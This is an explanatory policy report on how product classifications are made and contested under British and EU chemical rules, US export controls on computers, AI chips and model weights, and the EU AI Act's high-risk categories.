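Great Britain copied the CLP Regulation into its own law when it left the EU's system in January 2021. The British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), forms its own view of each opinion from the EU committee. HSE's *Updating the GB mandatory classification and labelling list (GB MCL List)* says that Britain may classify a substance differently from the EU if scientific data and wider policy considerations justify it. HSE writes a technical report on the hazard alone before it considers the possible impacts of a classification,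 according to its *Submitting a new or revised GB mandatory classification and labelling proposal*.

Titanium dioxide is one chemical that the EU and Britain came to classify differently. The EU entry was at first part of British law too, but according to Lisam, legal oversights delayed two batches of classifications. When Britain reinstated those batches in June 2024, it left titanium dioxide out. Until August 2025, the powder therefore needed a cancer warning in Northern Ireland, where EU chemicals law still applies, but not in Great Britain.

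The British authorities had the same rat studies as the EU. They also had the General Court's judgment, by then 19 months old, so the disagreement probably wasn't purely scientific. Britain acted on that judgment, which the EU had suspended during the appeal. The final judgment brought the EU to the same position, although it could easily have gone the other way, as Ćapeta had advised.

Such splits are fairly rare. CHEM Trust puts them at 11% of cases and attributes their rarity to the legal link between the British and EU systems, which obliged HSE to publish a technical report within six months of each EU opinion. Draft British regulations in early 2026 removed that deadline. HSE had told campaigners that the deadline was difficult to meet, and said it would still depart from EU decisions only in exceptional circumstances. The campaigners objected that the draft regulations didn't contain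 this promise.

Some differences come from the rules rather than from how regulators read the evidence. The EU has added a hazard class for chemicals that disrupt hormones, and it bans substances in that class from toys. Great Britain has not adopted the class, so HSE has no matching category for bisphenol A even if it agrees with the EU about the evidence. According to Fidra, bisphenol A can therefore still appear in toys in Great Britain but not in Northern Ireland.

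Since 21 May 2026, suppliers also no longer have to notify the regulator, HSE, of how they classify the substances they sell in Great Britain, according to its *Changes to the GB CLP Regulation*. This saves suppliers paperwork, but HSE will find it harder to notice when two of them put different warnings on the same chemical.

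## How do US exporters challenge the classification of a product?

US exporters classify most of their own products, much as chemical suppliers do in Britain and the EU. An exporter that is unsure can ask the government to decide, and can appeal to more senior officials if it disagrees with the answer. It can expect much less help from the courts. EU judges annulled the classification of titanium dioxide, but in 1996 a US judge held that Congress had barred the courts from reviewing whether a computer disk belonged on the government's arms list.

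### Two lists

Dual-use goods have both civilian and military uses. A night-vision camera, for example, can help find a lost hiker or an enemy soldier. The Commerce Department controls exports of these goods through the Commerce Control List, which is mostly detailed technical specifications. The State Department controls weapons and other defence items through the US Munitions List, which describes them in broad categories.

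Exporters usually prefer Commerce to control their products. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that State required a licence for exports to all destinations, with few exceptions. Many items on Commerce's list needed no licence for most countries. State's rules also prohibited most sales to China, while Commerce could allow many of them.

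Each entry on Commerce's list has a five-character code, such as 5D002 for encryption software. A product that falls under Commerce but matches no entry gets the label EAR99 and generally needs no licence, according to *Commodity Jurisdiction*, a guide from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security.

The exporter classifies its own product and is legally responsible if it gets the classification wrong. Exporters do this themselves because they have the technical data and officials could not examine every US export. In fiscal year 2023, goods shipped under a Commerce licence made up only 0.4% of US exports by value.

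*Preparing Successful Commodity Jurisdictions and CCATS Requests* (2021), a set of slides by the law firm Torres Law, explains that the two possible mistakes have different consequences. A company that treats a product controlled by the State Department as one controlled by the Commerce Department risks penalties for illegal exports. The opposite mistake mostly creates unnecessary work, although Commerce may also penalise the company. A cautious company therefore has reason to choose the State Department's stricter list, and may then lose customers to a less cautious competitor.

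### Asking the State Department

An exporter that is unsure which list covers its product can ask the State Department to decide by filing a commodity jurisdiction request. Filing is free, and the department estimates that the form takes four hours. The applicant supplies technical specifications, brochures and a history of how the company designed the product and who has used it. The law firm Torres Law advises applicants to argue for the result they want and to watch for exaggerated claims in their marketing.

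The current rule, eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests*, tells officials to consider a product's form and fit, its function and performance, and the history the applicant has provided. A civilian product can fall under State's control if it performs as well as a listed defence item. The main steps are:

1. The exporter files the form electronically.
2. State consults the Defense and Commerce Departments, and other agencies and industry where appropriate.
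3. State sends a preliminary response within 10 working days of receiving a complete request.
4. If State hasn't made a final decision after 45 days, the exporter can ask in writing for faster handling.
5. An exporter that disagrees with the decision can ask the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Defense Trade Controls to reconsider it, and should get an answer within 30 days.
6. It can then appeal to the Assistant Secretary for Political-Military Affairs, for whom the rule sets no deadline.

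Exporters can ask the State Department for faster handling, but this right is weak because further delay has no effect on the product's classification. By contrast, if the FDA's Office of Combination Products misses its 60-day deadline, the company's own recommendation takes effect.

State can also control a product that no existing entry describes by placing it in Category XXI, a catch-all. It must first find that the product gives a critical military or intelligence advantage, taking into account its performance and how other countries control such items. By contrast, a new type of medical device starts in the highest class by default.

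While a request is pending, State's controls generally apply to the product. GAO described a company that waited more than a year for a decision and could not compete for a significant contract in China while it waited. State eventually decided that the product fell under Commerce's controls. If the company had classified the product itself instead of asking, it could have bid. Exporters with doubts therefore have a reason not to ask, and officials from two companies told GAO that past delays had made them reluctant to file again.

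The State Department generally accepts requests only from the manufacturer or someone the manufacturer has authorised, though the department can make exceptions. When it renewed its form in 2026, several commenters asked it to let members of the public file requests about products they believed companies were exporting illegally. The department refused in its *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submission*, saying that people should send it such suspicions as tips. It treats tips as confidential and does not tell the sender what it did about them.

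The State Department generally publishes each product's name, maker and description, with the result and the date. Other companies can then see how it classified similar products, but the published entry doesn't have to explain why. The department also uses these cases to identify parts of the munitions list that need changing, so a question from one company can lead to a new rule for all exporters.

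### Asking the Commerce Department

An exporter that knows its product falls under Commerce's export controls, but not which entry applies, can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs those controls, for an official classification. The bureau must answer within 14 calendar days. A request can normally cover up to six items. For each one, the exporter proposes a code and supplies the measurements that the entry depends on. The bureau replies with a code or the label EAR99.

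This reply does not establish that the product falls under Commerce. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2010) made clear in a rule change that nobody could rely on its classifications for that purpose, including those it had already issued. A company can therefore hold an official Commerce code for a product and still break the law by exporting it without a licence from State.

Exporters can contest a classification under Part 756 of the export regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security reproduces as *Appeals and Judicial Review*. The exporter has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary who heads the bureau. It must explain in writing how the decision harms it and why the bureau should change the classification. It can also request an informal hearing, which the Under Secretary may refuse.

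The Under Secretary can hand the appeal to another official in the bureau, so an exporter may never get a decision from anyone outside the office that classified its product. Whoever decides the appeal must give reasons and do so within "a reasonable time", and the decision is final. The original classification applies throughout the appeal unless the Under Secretary agrees to suspend it.

Exporters cannot use Part 756 to contest the issuing, amendment or revocation of a regulation. Nor can they use it to contest most penalties or a refusal to take a company off the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive US goods. Of these exclusions, the one for regulations matters most for classification. An exporter can argue that the bureau put its product under the wrong entry, but it cannot appeal because the entry itself is out of date. It can ask the bureau to change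 the entry at any time, but it cannot appeal under Part 756 if the bureau declines.

### Phil Karn's disk

In February 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether it controlled exports of *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that included printed source code for several encryption algorithms. In less than three weeks the department decided that it did not, but added that this answer did not cover the disks of source code that readers could order from Schneier. Karn later sued, and Judge Charles Richey described these events in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996).

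Karn then submitted a disk containing the code printed in the book. State ruled that the disk was a defence article, under the munitions-list entry for cryptographic software. The classification made a large practical difference, because *Legal Cases*, an archive kept by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, describes State as routinely denying export approval and Commerce as routinely granting it.

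Karn argued that the code on the disk was as public as the code in the book, and that State's rules exempted public information. The government answered that the exemption covered only "technical data", and that encryption software was not technical data. State took almost four months to reject Karn's first appeal and more than six to reject the second. The second rejection came in June 1995, fifteen months after Karn submitted the disk.

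Karn sued that September. The law on arms exports bars courts from reviewing the designation of items as defence articles "in regulations". Karn argued that this protected only the writing of the munitions list, and that a court could still decide whether a particular product fitted an entry on it. Judge Richey called that reading "strained and unreasonable". In his view, telling an exporter that an item is on the list is part of designating it.

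Richey also worried that allowing such suits would "open the floodgates to litigation", because every exporter with an unwelcome answer could go to court. This is less convincing given that State decided about 220 requests a year in the late 1990s, and more than a third of the products went to Commerce. Karn's reading also had some support in the text, since no regulation mentioned the disk. Richey's better argument was that courts could not review Commerce's classifications of dual-use goods either, and it would be odd if they had more power over arms.

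A prosecution can depend on a classification that a court will not review. In the earlier case that Richey cited on this point, the government prosecuted a company for exporting laser mirrors without a Commerce licence, and the appeal court refused to consider whether the mirrors were on Commerce's list. If a case reaches court, Commerce's current rules let the government show the judge classified evidence in private, but under the rules this does not imply any right to judicial review.

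Karn could still argue that the restriction was unconstitutional. Richey assumed that source code could count as speech, but found that the government was controlling the disk because a computer could use it to encrypt messages, not because of any ideas the code expressed. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had said that the spread of encryption products would make its work harder. Karn replied that the code was already available abroad through the book and the internet. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy, which he said was not for a court to settle.

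Richey found it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, because Karn had conceded that using the code in the book took more time and effort. But it took only a little more, since anyone could type in the code or scan the pages, and that would hardly have been an obstacle for a foreign intelligence service.

The mathematician Daniel Bernstein had more success with a constitutional challenge in California. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had already invalidated parts of the State Department's rules by the time of *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997).

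Karn appealed, but on 30 December 1996, before the appeals court had ruled, the government moved control of encryption software from State to Commerce. The appeals court sent the case back for reconsideration without deciding whether Richey had been right. Commerce then classified the disk under its own encryption rules and offered Karn an appeal under Part 756, with a decision within 45 days. Karn instead returned to the district court, without a final answer from his first lawsuit. In January 2000 the government relaxed its controls on publicly available encryption source code, which largely removed the restriction Karn had been fighting. WHOOP likewise got relief for its blood pressure feature from a change of policy, after arguing about the old rules had not worked.

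### What auditors found in 2002

GAO examined how both departments handled requests in the years after Karn's case. Between fiscal years 1998 and 2001, Commerce completed 12,457 classification requests and referred only 40 of them to State and Defense. GAO counted another 253 that seemed to meet Commerce's criteria for referral.

That number overstates the possible misclassifications. In 212 of the 253 cases, Commerce had declined to classify the product and told the company that State controlled it or should review it. In the other 41, it had classified the product without consulting anyone. Commerce denied that it had misclassified anything, but GAO gave examples, including equipment for analysing missile flight tests.

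In another case, Commerce's classification allowed a company to export explosive detectors to most countries without a licence. A competitor was losing business because it sold the same devices under State licences, which took longer to get. The competitor told State, which ruled that the devices were under its control. Officials might otherwise never have noticed, because about two-thirds of Commerce's classifications were for items that generally needed no licence for most destinations. Competitors can therefore help officials find products classed too low, at least when they are following the stricter rules themselves.

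Both departments often missed their deadlines. Commerce met its 14-day deadline in 13% of cases and took a median of 39 days. State exceeded the 95-day limit set by the White House's National Security Council in 62% of 802 decisions, with a median of 118 days. One reason was that Commerce and Defense were supposed to send their views within 45 days but took medians of 81 and 69. When both replied, they disagreed 35% of the time, which added a median of 51 days.

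A dispute between the departments could also stop the process. State put on hold 33 requests about space equipment, most of them from 1999, while officials argued over what a new satellite law covered. Meanwhile, four of the companies exported through State, and another exported through Commerce on Commerce's advice. Neither department had given companies with pending requests written instructions.

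### Waiting times since then

Commerce's delays have grown much longer, although the 14-day deadline still applies.

| Fiscal year | Classification requests completed | Average days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 3,128 | 52 |
| 2021 | 3,317 | 60 |
| 2022 | 3,319 | 141 |
| 2023 | 3,700 | 201 |

The figures for 2020 and 2021 come from *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump*, a summary of official data by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The later figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *2022 Annual Report* and its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2023. The figures are averages, so a few very old cases could have raised them, and they are not directly comparable with GAO's medians.

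The number of requests rose by only 12% between 2021 and 2023, but the average wait more than tripled. Over the same period, the average time for an export licence rose from 26 to 38 days. Commerce officials told GAO in 2002 that they put licences first because customers were waiting for the goods. The same priority probably explains part of why waits for classification have recently grown faster than waits for licences, especially as the bureau also had to introduce sweeping controls on exports to Russia in 2022.

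More money has not solved the problem. A later GAO review found that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024. The bureau used its largest recent increases mainly for the Russia controls and a new office on the security of technology supply chains, and it had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed.

Licensing has since slowed too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 puts the average at 62 days for about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, which included a 43-day government shutdown. The main text contains no figure for classification requests, so it is hard to tell whether exporters still wait 201 days.

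State expects about 300 commodity jurisdiction requests a year and has three staff members to process them. Its 2026 estimate covers the cost of this work but not how long applicants wait. Commerce sent State recommendations on 191 requests in fiscal 2023, down from 248 in fiscal 2022.

One proposal is to let AI do some of the classifying. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* (2026), by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on a few sample products. The model recognised a controlled chipmaking machine from a name the researchers had mistyped, but it sometimes relied on hints in the questions. The institute recommends a pilot with realistic files and a wider range of products.

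It argues that no errors are acceptable, and that checking an answer takes as much work as producing one. A model would therefore save time only if it were at least as reliable as a licensing officer. GAO's examples suggest that officers make mistakes too, so a pilot would need to measure the officers' error rate as well as the model's, preferably on products whose classification State, Defense and Commerce have already agreed on.

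## What happens when products outgrow export-control thresholds?

An exporter that thinks an entry on the Commerce Department's list is out of date has no right of appeal. This matters most for computers and chips, because the list describes them by performance and each generation is faster than the last. A limit that covers only supercomputers when officials write it may cover office machines a few years later. Officials then have to raise the limit, find a better measure, or keep requiring licenses for ordinary products.

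### Computer limits from 1996 to 2006

In the 1990s the US government rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Engineers calculated the rating from a machine's design, without running it. A higher rating meant more raw speed, but GAO pointed out that it did not show how a machine would perform on a particular task.

New rules in January 1996 put countries into four tiers (GAO, 1998). The rules essentially prohibited sales to tier 4 countries, which the government linked to terrorism. Tier 3 included China, India and Russia. To sell there, a company needed a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military or involved in weapons proliferation, and above 7,000 MTOPS for any other buyer. Between the two limits, the exporter had to work out which kind of buyer it had.

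That arrangement soon failed. In 1997 several computers went to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military buyer in China without a licence, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. That November Congress passed a law, reproduced in the U.S. Code, that required exporters to notify Commerce of proposed sales of computers above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries, so that officials could decide whether a sale needed a licence.

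The law also slowed increases in the notification level. Before raising it, the president had to send Congress a report and wait 180 days. During the wait, exporters kept filing notices for machines that the president already considered too common to control. In October 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

The licence limits for tier 3 rose quickly all the same:

| Announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
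| --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Officials justified the increases mainly by arguing that buyers could get comparable computers anyway. According to IT World Canada, officials in 2002 expected systems with 32 Intel Itanium processors to become widely available and concluded that other countries would sell such machines if the United States didn't.

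GAO found that it could not assess the July 1999 limits because the government had not said which security interests they protected, or how countries of concern could benefit from computers at each level. After the 2002 increase, it again called for a more thorough analysis. Officials can tell from the availability of computers that a limit has stopped working, but where they should set the next one depends on what a foreign military could do with a faster machine.

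Buyers could also get around a limit on single machines by linking several together. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counted clusters of easily available workstations or personal computers as high-performance computers. Each workstation in such a cluster could be well under the limit when it left the United States.

In 2006 Commerce replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance. It counts only high-precision arithmetic and gives vector processors three times the weight of ordinary ones, because vector processors were typical of purpose-built supercomputers. This let officials keep controls on specialised supercomputers while lifting them from many machines built from mass-produced processors.

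### Chips designed to fit under the limit

In October 2022 Commerce set performance limits for the chips that train AI models. A chip needed a licence for China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also scored at least 4,800 on this measure:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then produced the A800 for China, with the same computing power but links of 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the H800 from its faster H100 chip in much the same way. Slower links hinder training one model across thousands of chips, but each chip could still calculate as fast as before.

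A year later the bureau tightened the rules to close loopholes, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reported. The bureau dropped the condition on links and kept the score, now called total processing performance (TPP). Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence for China. The bureau also added "performance density", TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a maker could have split one powerful processor into several small chips, each under the limit. A lower band covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

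Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 (148 × 16), 1.3% below the 2,400 limit. Its area of 814 square millimetres gave it a density of 2.9, so it did not meet the second condition either.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | Over the 2022 limits |
| Nvidia A800 | 312 | 4,992 | Under the 2022 limits because of slower links, over the 2023 limits |
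| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | Under the 2023 limits |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | Over the 2023 limits |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | Over the 2023 limits |

The scores come from the makers' published specifications. The 2023 limits left Chinese buyers with much less computing power, since the H20 has about 15% of the H200's. But neither measure included memory, and the H20 could read its memory faster than the H100 could, which helps when a company runs a finished model for its users. Once the bureau had published a formula, Nvidia could meet the limits by cutting computing power while keeping the memory fast.

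### Letters to named companies

The bureau can stop a sale without changing the list by informing a company individually that it needs a licence for a particular product, customer or use. Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The notice takes effect at once, and officials can give it orally if they confirm it in writing within two working days. The bureau used such letters to stop Nvidia's sales of the A100 and H100 to China in August 2022, about six weeks before the first chip limits.

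In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, even though the chip still met the published limits. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. Three months later the government assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

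A letter lets officials restrict a product for a feature the formula missed without waiting for a new formula. But it also removes most of the formula's value, because a chip takes years to develop and its designer can't rely on the published numbers to tell whether it will be restricted. In May 2025, the designer of a chip like the H20 could have checked every one of those numbers without finding the restriction. Other companies usually learn of a letter only if the recipient discloses it. Nvidia disclosed its letter because it had to inform its shareholders, but a private company may not have to disclose one.

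### The H200 stays in its class

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The H200 kept its classification, and every sale to China still needed a licence. Officials had previously applied a presumption of refusal, but they would now decide case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

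The H200 is well inside both limits. AMD's MI325X, the other chip the rule gives as an example, has a TPP only 88 points below the 21,000 limit. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, is far above it. Officials seem to have decided which products to allow and then chosen a number that fitted them.

The exporter has to meet several conditions:

- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay orders from US customers.
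- Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the company has shipped for use in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.
- An independent US laboratory must test samples from every shipment to confirm the performance stated in the application.

The laboratory can't have a financial interest in any party to the sale. Its task is narrower than a European notified body's, because it only checks whether a chip performs as described.

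The new policy did not produce steady sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that by July more Chinese buyers had licences, but deliveries were still negligible and both governments were scrutinising the trade. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in one quarter. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that in November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping them and left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast. So as of early December, Nvidia could get a licence to sell the H200 in China but wasn't selling it there.

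### A holding category for new items

Some products are too new to have an entry on the list. In 2012 the bureau created the 0Y521 series for items that it wants to control before it has written a permanent entry (Squire Patton Boggs, 2020). An item normally stays in the series for one year. If the bureau neither extends the control nor gives the item a permanent entry, the item becomes EAR99 and generally needs no licence. The automatic class III classification of new medical devices has no such time limit.

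In January 2020, Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) added certain AI software for analysing satellite and other geographic images to the series, requiring a licence for every destination except Canada. The control covered only software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model that is good at recognising objects in pictures. The software also had to have all of several listed features, including a graphical user interface. A developer could in principle escape the control by leaving out one of these features, much as Nvidia escaped the first chip limits by using slower links.

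Within the first year, the United States proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. If the other members had agreed, foreign competitors would have faced the same restriction. They hadn't agreed by January 2021, so the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the control for a year, and in January 2022 it did so again. The second extension ran to 5 January 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Extended for Geospatial Imagery Software*.

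That used up the three years the rules normally allow. To keep the software in the series longer, the Under Secretary had to find that doing so was in the interest of national security or foreign policy. The time limits force officials to review a temporary control every year, but they do little to speed up an agreement that depends on other governments.

### The attempt to control model weights

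A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and someone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, put the weights of some advanced models on the Commerce Control List for the first time.

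The new entry, 4E091, covered closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Faegre Drinker client note, 2025). The threshold is roughly 17 times the compute used to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens.

The rule's coverage also changed with the market. It exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models less powerful than the most advanced open one, even if they had passed 10²⁶ operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes these exemptions and another for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries, which could export their weights anywhere except arms-embargoed countries.

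With a moving reference like this, officials would not have had to keep raising the limit as they did for computers. But someone still has to decide which of two models is more powerful, which is hard when one is better at programming and the other at biology. A foreign developer, such as a Chinese company, could also have lifted the US control on a closed American model by publishing the weights of a stronger one.

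None of this was tested in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and that month Kessler told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Industry and US allies had objected to it. Lisa Su, the head of AMD, told senators that her company was "happy" to see it go and hoped for simpler rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought the aim should be to lead in spreading AI technology rather than to stop its spread, but added that this did not mean having no guardrails. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) quoted both.

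An instruction not to enforce a rule doesn't repeal it. GAO examined the non-enforcement policy under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress reject agency rules. The law firm Pillsbury later advised clients that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. Companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore the rule.

The AI Diffusion Rule had also moved a November 2023 licence requirement to a different section of the regulations. The requirement covered advanced chips shipped anywhere to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that exporters asked whether it had been suspended along with the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) answered on 31 May 2026, more than a year after it had stopped enforcing the rule, that the requirement still applied because it was older than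 the rule.

### From single chips to data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security finally repealed most of the rule, including the entry for model weights, on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no new control on weights among the main changes.

The November rule addresses a gap in the chip controls that let Chinese companies rent time in other countries on advanced chips they couldn't buy. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau with more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s at 15,824 TPP each. The rule counts chips together when they are in linked data centres that work as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold simply by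 spreading them over several buildings. Officials in the 1990s had no such way to count clusters of small computers.

It exempts systems that recommend products or social media posts, which officials don't consider the same kind of threat. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports.

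The rule also makes it harder for some foreign designers to have their chips made. Since January 2025, foundries, which make chips that other companies design, have had to presume that certain advanced chips are over the limit and meant for data centres. They need a licence to ship these chips unless they can overcome that presumption. The November rule removes some of the ways to do so, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. A foundry may not know how its customer will use a chip, so a presumption is safer than trusting the designer's own classification. However, it can hold up a harmless product if the designer lacks the right evidence.

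The new threshold will become outdated, as the old ones did. A data centre would reach 12 million TPP with about 330 B200s, and will need even fewer later chips to reach it. Unless the bureau raises the threshold, the rule will cover smaller and smaller installations.

### Acting first and consulting later

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the bureau change its rules without prior notice or comment. The November rule took effect the day it was published, and companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on it. Data centres that already serve the affected customers need a licence by 17 February to continue, which leaves the bureau about four weeks to consider objections. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) also commented on the October 2023 chip rule two months after it had taken effect.

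Johnson (2026) writes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that agencies often keep this kind of rule for emergencies. It makes sense when a control gets stricter, because buyers who know months ahead that a chip will need a licence can stock up on it. That argument doesn't apply to the January 2026 rule, which made the H200 easier to sell, because buyers have little reason to stock up before a control is loosened. Congress once made the president wait up to six months before loosening the computer rules, but the H200 policy changed on the day of publication.

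Comments might also have caught practical mistakes. Morrison Foerster expect arguments over how the November rule adds up linked data centres, and call some of its statements about the legal status of past data-centre deals "contestable". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so the bureau's staff may not be the right people to ask about these problems.

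Exporters and their critics also disagree about whether to allow sales to China at all. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that restrictions could help the Chinese company Huawei build a protected market, while Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, opposes selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports both positions. With a better formula, chip designers would at least know which products need a licence, but this disagreement would remain.

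At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with the export rules. Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, wanted the door to such chips "slammed shut". Smugglers don't apply for licences, so moving the threshold would do little to stop them. The bureau would have to find out where the chips go after the first sale, and the November rule leaves much of that work to exporters and data centres.

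## How can a classification under the EU AI Act be contested?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies both AI models and AI systems, and the rules for contesting the two classifications have little in common. For models, the Act sets a compute threshold, now in force, and lets the provider (the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market) argue that a model above the threshold belongs in the lower class. The Act classifies systems, the finished products that people use, by their purpose.

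### When is an AI system high-risk?

Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies to products covered by certain EU safety laws, including those on medical devices. In this case, an AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if an outside body, called a notified body, must assess the product. A dispute over whether diagnostic software belongs in device class I or IIa can therefore also decide its status under the AI Act, because of the two, only class IIa requires a notified body.

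The second route to high-risk classification is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and migration. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, use suitable data, make human oversight possible and assess each system's conformity before they sell it.

The provider makes the first classification, based on the system's intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this purpose includes whatever the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A chatbot company can't avoid the high-risk class by banning recruitment in its terms of service if its marketing shows recruiters using the product. The FDA treated WHOOP's disclaimers similarly. If a provider presents a product as useful for almost anything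 and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended.

A provider unsure of a classification can ask the Commission's AI Act Service Desk or a national authority. The draft does not mention a binding ruling like the one a US manufacturer can get on whether its product is a drug or a device.

### The four exceptions

Under Article 6(3), a system with a use on the Annex III list is still not high-risk if the provider intends it for one of these tasks:

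- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into folders or spotting duplicates
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished, such as polishing a drafted text
- detecting patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, without replacing or influencing the original judgement unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching files.

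A system needs to meet only one exception, but a system that profiles people cannot use any of them. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as someone's health, reliability or performance at work.

The European Commission reads the exceptions narrowly and rules out any separate test of whether a system is harmless. A provider therefore can't use safety data, however good, to leave the high-risk class if its system does none of the four exempt tasks. But a system that fits an exception is exempt even if some risk remains.

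### A worked example: software for job applications

Suppose a company sells software that helps employers handle job applications. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, so the software is high-risk unless an exception applies. If the software only recognises the information in each CV and files it in a database that recruiters can search, the Commission considers the software exempt. The draft calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the clause on preparatory tasks. Providers have to record which exception they rely on, so this slip would cause some confusion if it remained in the final version.

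The company then adds a feature that scores each applicant and shows recruiters the top five, which makes the system high-risk. A recruiter still takes the final decision, but in the Commission's view it is enough that the ranking appreciably influences that decision. Scoring people on their suitability would probably also count as profiling, which rules out every exception. Selling the database and the ranking tool as separate modules would not help, because the Commission would treat modules that jointly influence a decision as one system.

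Products that fall between these two versions are difficult to classify. Under the draft, a tool is high-risk if it takes criteria such as years of experience, finds matching profiles and produces a shortlist. But a recruiter could type the same criteria into the search box of an exempt database and also get a list of matching CVs. The two products might differ only in whether the software puts the best match first.

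The classification also depends on who uses the software. A tool that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker falls outside the list of high-risk uses if only the jobseeker sees the results. If an employment agency uses similar software to match its clients with vacancies, the Commission considers it high-risk.

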